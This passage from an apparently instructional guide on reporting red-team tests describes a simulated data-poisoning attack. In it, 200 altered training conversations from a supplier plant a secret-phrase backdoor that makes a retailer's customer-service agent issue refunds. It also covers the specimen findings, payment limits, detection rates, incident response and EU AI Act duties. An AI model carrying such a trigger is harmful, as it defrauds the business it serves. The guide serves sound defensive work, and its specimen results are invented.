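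The client still has to decide whether a fix is worth paying for, and it can do this without a likelihood figure by calculating the break-even point:

break-even chance per year = yearly cost of the control / loss it prevents per incident

The retailer then only has to judge whether the real chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating the chance itself.

### What belongs in a recommendation

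A recommendation should name the control and the attack step it interrupts. "Improve data security" names neither, so nobody could tell when the work was finished. Each recommendation also needs an owner, a cost and a deadline. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) has the client assign each finding to an owner and put one manager in charge of the plan.

The same guidance requires the plan to cover the risk of not acting and, where relevant, the risk of the fix itself. For example, a daily refund limit that is too low could leave honest customers waiting. The recommendation should also estimate the residual risk and describe a retest that the control could fail, because a retest it can't fail wouldn't show whether it works.

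The ECB requires separate recommendations for root causes. The retailer could delete 200 altered conversations and still be just as vulnerable next month, because nobody there compares the refunds in its training data with its refund policy. Testers see only part of an organisation, so the ECB treats their account of root causes as provisional. The testers and defenders then discuss that account when they replay the attack together.

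### Ranking the fixes on a limited budget

Suppose the retailer's finance team estimates that a gang could take $500,000 over a long weekend from an agent without payment limits. With the limits described earlier, fraud can take about $800 a day before honest customers start to wait, or $72,000 if nobody notices for 90 days. The limits therefore prevent at least $428,000 of the loss. Their main cost is 40 minutes of staff approvals a day, or $7,300 a year at $30 an hour. They break even if the chance of such an attack is about 1.7% a year (7,300 / 428,000).

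That is slightly above the assessor's highest estimate for an outsider at supplier A, so this threat alone doesn't justify the limits. But the limits also reduce losses from a hostile employee, a backdoor in the base model, a prompt injection in a customer's message and the agent's ordinary mistakes. The combined chance of a loss from any of these causes is probably well above 1.7%.

Improving detection is a worse option than approvals. The reviewer described earlier, who recognises one altered conversation in twenty, would need 295 hours per delivery for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30 an hour, that costs $8,850, more than a year of approvals, and it gives no protection against a backdoor in the base model.

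Limits on what the model may do can therefore come before better detection, because they reduce the loss whether or not anyone recognises the cause. This order depends on software being able to cap the harm. A model that summarises medical notes has no equivalent of a $30 ceiling, since one wrong summary could injure a patient, so its owner might do better to spend first on controls at the supplier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks, though it gives no measurements.

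The client should redo the calculation after choosing each control, because one control can reduce the benefit of another. If a second check on edits at supplier A halved a 1.6% chance of compromise, it would save an average of $4,000 a year without the payment limits, but only $576 with them. *Security Assessment Report Template*, a guide for practitioners, also suggests considering the team's capacity to deliver the fixes, which matters because a few finished controls usually protect a client better than many half-finished ones.

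### A specimen report for the retailer

All the results, costs and deadlines in this specimen are invented. "We" means the red team.

**Summary for executives**

We tested whether someone at supplier A could make the customer-service agent pay refunds that customers aren't owed. When we altered 200 of the agent's 40,000 training conversations, two of three test agents issued a test refund in most chats that contained a secret phrase, and nobody raised a concern before the planned release date. We altered the conversations ourselves and did not investigate whether anyone has tampered with the real ones. We recommend that within 30 days, and before spending more on finding bad data, the retailer limit what the agent can pay without a person's approval.

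**Finding 1**

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Someone who can alter 200 of supplier A's conversations can make a retrained agent issue a refund command when a customer types a secret phrase. |
| Level of demonstration | 4 of 5. The behaviour was present in the version that the retailer would release. |
| Conditions | We assumed that an administrator at supplier A was hostile and knew the refund command. We used a copy of the retailer's pipeline. All 200 altered conversations passed intake and made up 0.5% of the training set. |
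| Result with the phrase | The three agents issued the test refund in 87% (82.7–90.3%), 78% (73.0–82.3%) and 3% (1.6–5.6%) of 300 chats each. Two of three runs passed the agreed 10% threshold. With 95% confidence, the attack works in at least 13.5% of training runs. |
| Result without the phrase | No agent issued the test refund in 300 chats. The two affected agents' scores on 10,000 ordinary tasks were within 0.1 points of the matched clean agents' scores, with a margin of error of 0.8 points. |
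| Matched clean runs | Three agents trained on unaltered data never issued the test refund, with or without the phrase. |
| Detection | Prompted, with data only. After a warning, staff named all three altered deliveries in 38 hours. They flagged 41 of 300 altered conversations and 620 of 29,700 unaltered ones. |
| Likelihood | Not measured. We judge the chance that an outsider does this through supplier A to be between 0.0015% and 1.6% a year, based on breaches at similar companies and guesses about motive. We have no estimate for employees. |
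| Not tested | The payment system's fraud checks; a refund with a genuine reason code; fewer than 200 altered conversations with this behaviour; other secret phrases; the base model; the agent now in service; supplier A's security |
| Root cause (provisional) | Nobody checks refunds in training data against policy, and the agent can pay any refund without approval. |
| Ratings | Impact: high. Ease: moderate, because the attacker needs an administrator's access. Detectability: poor. Confidence: high that the attack can work, low on how often it would. |
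| Priority | High if supplier A is compromised |

**Recommendations, in order of priority**

| Part | 1. Limit payments | 2. Check refunds in training data | 3. Require a second approval at supplier A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A person approves refunds above $30. Each customer gets one automatic refund a month. The agent pays at most $2,000 a day. | Software compares every refund in the training conversations with the order record and refund policy. | A second person approves any edit made after review. |
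| Step it interrupts | The payment | Training on altered data | The alteration |
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of machine learning | Supplier manager |
| Deadline | 30 days | 90 days | Next contract renewal, in six months |
| Cost | $7,300 a year, plus five days of engineering | $12,000 to build, plus staff time for false alarms | 25 staff hours per delivery, or about $750 |
| Residual risk | About $800 a day, for as long as nobody notices. Tired staff may approve bad requests. | The check misses refunds that policy leaves to staff and harms that don't involve refunds. | An intruder could steal two accounts. A freelancer could write bad conversations from the start. |
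| Retest | Send refund commands that break each limit to a copy of the payment system. Add 20 improper requests to the approval queue. Pass: the system blocks every command and staff refuse at least 19 requests. | Hide 100 new undeserved refunds among 9,900 normal conversations. Pass: the check flags at least 95 of them and at most 99 normal ones. | Watch an administrator try to release an edited conversation alone. Pass: every attempt fails. |

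The first retest doesn't need a poisoned agent, because a short script can send the commands. The second retest should use ordinary reason codes, because the test code would be too easy to detect.

The retailer could reasonably decline the third recommendation. With payment limits in place, it may cost more than the refund fraud it would prevent. But it would also protect against harms that the limits don't cover, such as an agent giving out customers' addresses. The ECB lets a bank leave a finding unaddressed for now if the risk is acceptable or the cost greatly outweighs the benefit, as long as the bank justifies the decision.

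### Two overclaims and their corrections

| Overclaim | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| "Supplier A is compromised." | "If someone at supplier A altered 200 conversations, they could plant a backdoor in the agent. We made the alterations in this test ourselves and did not examine supplier A's systems." |
| "The model is clean." | "We scanned this version of the agent with two methods and found no backdoor. The same methods found two of the three backdoors that we had planted in similar agents. They could miss others, and we did not examine the base model." |

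In the first overclaim, the red team accuses a company of something nobody investigated, which could lead to a lawsuit. The second is more tempting because clients want to hear it, but Reese and colleagues found that defenders can't be certain of it. The accurate version (also with invented results) includes how well the scan worked on known cases, so the client can decide how reassured to be.

### What to tell supplier A

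The supplier manager should tell supplier A that the retailer simulated a compromise on a copy of an old delivery and isn't accusing anyone. The manager should also explain which change the retailer wants and why, without sharing the altered conversations or the secret phrase. If supplier A does employ a hostile administrator, those details would show that person what gets through the retailer's checks.

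The payment limits take only 30 days to put in place, so it makes sense to do that before this conversation. A joint exercise, however, can expose weaknesses in supplier A's own systems, and supplier A should hear about those at once, particularly if they put its other customers at risk.

### Who sees the technical detail

Under the ECB's rules, testers replace the client's name with a codename, restrict access to the report and keep a register of everyone who receives a copy. A supervisor can ask for a version without sensitive information, including anything attackers could readily use. For the retailer, that means the secret phrase, the wording of the altered conversations and the exact checks that failed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes an overview for people who weren't involved in the test. Engineers need to know which checks failed, but the overview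 is enough for the board.

The ECB also requires a list of anything the testers may have left on the client's systems, identified by details such as file names and hashes. The retailer's testers already have this in their register of altered conversations.

Some clients hire testers through an outside law firm to protect the report from disclosure in court, a practice CIS describes as increasingly popular. Before the test, the retailer should ask its lawyer whether this would work where it operates, and whether engineers and supplier A could still see what they need.

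### If the testers find signs of a real compromise

Suppose the testers notice 14 conversations in the March delivery that grant undeserved refunds after the same odd phrase. They stop the test, as the scope statement requires, and check their register to see whether they planted the conversations themselves. If they didn't, they report them to the retailer's incident team, and nobody destroys any data or logs. The team will immediately need an incident response plan for the retailer's AI supply chain, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to have.

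The retailer should stop training on supplier A's data, and either turn on the payment limits or return to a version of the agent from before March. It should telephone a senior person at supplier A rather than email the usual contact, because an intruder may be reading the supplier's email and the contact could be involved.

The first notice should contain only what the testers saw: "We found 14 conversations that break the refund policy after the same phrase. We did not put them there." There may be an innocent explanation, such as one writer reusing a bad template. Investigators have to find out who wrote the conversations and whether the agent learned from them, and they should report their conclusions separately.

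### Retesting later

A finding should stay open until its retest passes. Like the blind exercise, each retest needs new altered conversations. Even after a pass, the retailer should repeat the relevant tests when it changes its base model or intake software, and before anyone raises the $30 limit.

### Which legal duties apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act addresses data poisoning directly, but that part doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical safeguards for "high-risk" AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate the training data. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which might not describe an administrator with permission to edit the data, but the sentence on data poisoning doesn't have that restriction.

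Article 15 was due to apply to the first of these systems from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed that date.

| Duty | Who has it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, including measures against data poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring; from August 2, 2028, for regulated products such as medical devices |
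| Article 25(4), a written agreement on the information and help that a supplier must give | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Same dates; the 2026 amendment adds fines |
| Article 55, including cybersecurity | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Applies now |
| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Banks and other financial firms | Applies now |

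The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since customer service isn't one of the listed uses, but a lawyer should confirm this. A bank that trains a credit-scoring model on bought data should start preparing for Article 15. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A lawyer should also decide whether retraining on a new delivery counts as a significant change.

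Article 25(4) covers suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes" but doesn't mention training data. A labelling firm seems to provide a service, but it is less clear whether the article covers a company that sells a finished dataset. A client with a high-risk system would be wise to get the agreement in writing from both.

*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that the postponement doesn't suspend duties that already applied, such as those for general-purpose models. The developer of the retailer's base model may therefore have duties under Article 55, though that article doesn't mention data poisoning by name. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

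DORA has applied since January 17, 2025, and the ECB (2025) notes that it provides for penetration tests based on real threats at selected financial firms. A bank selected for these tests should ask its supervisor whether they could include a test of its training data.

Clients don't yet have an official standard to follow for Article 15. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives a presumption of compliance with the Act. That standard covers quality management, and the others are still in development. The European Union will also treat some high-risk products as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet the relevant conditions of its Cyber Resilience Act.
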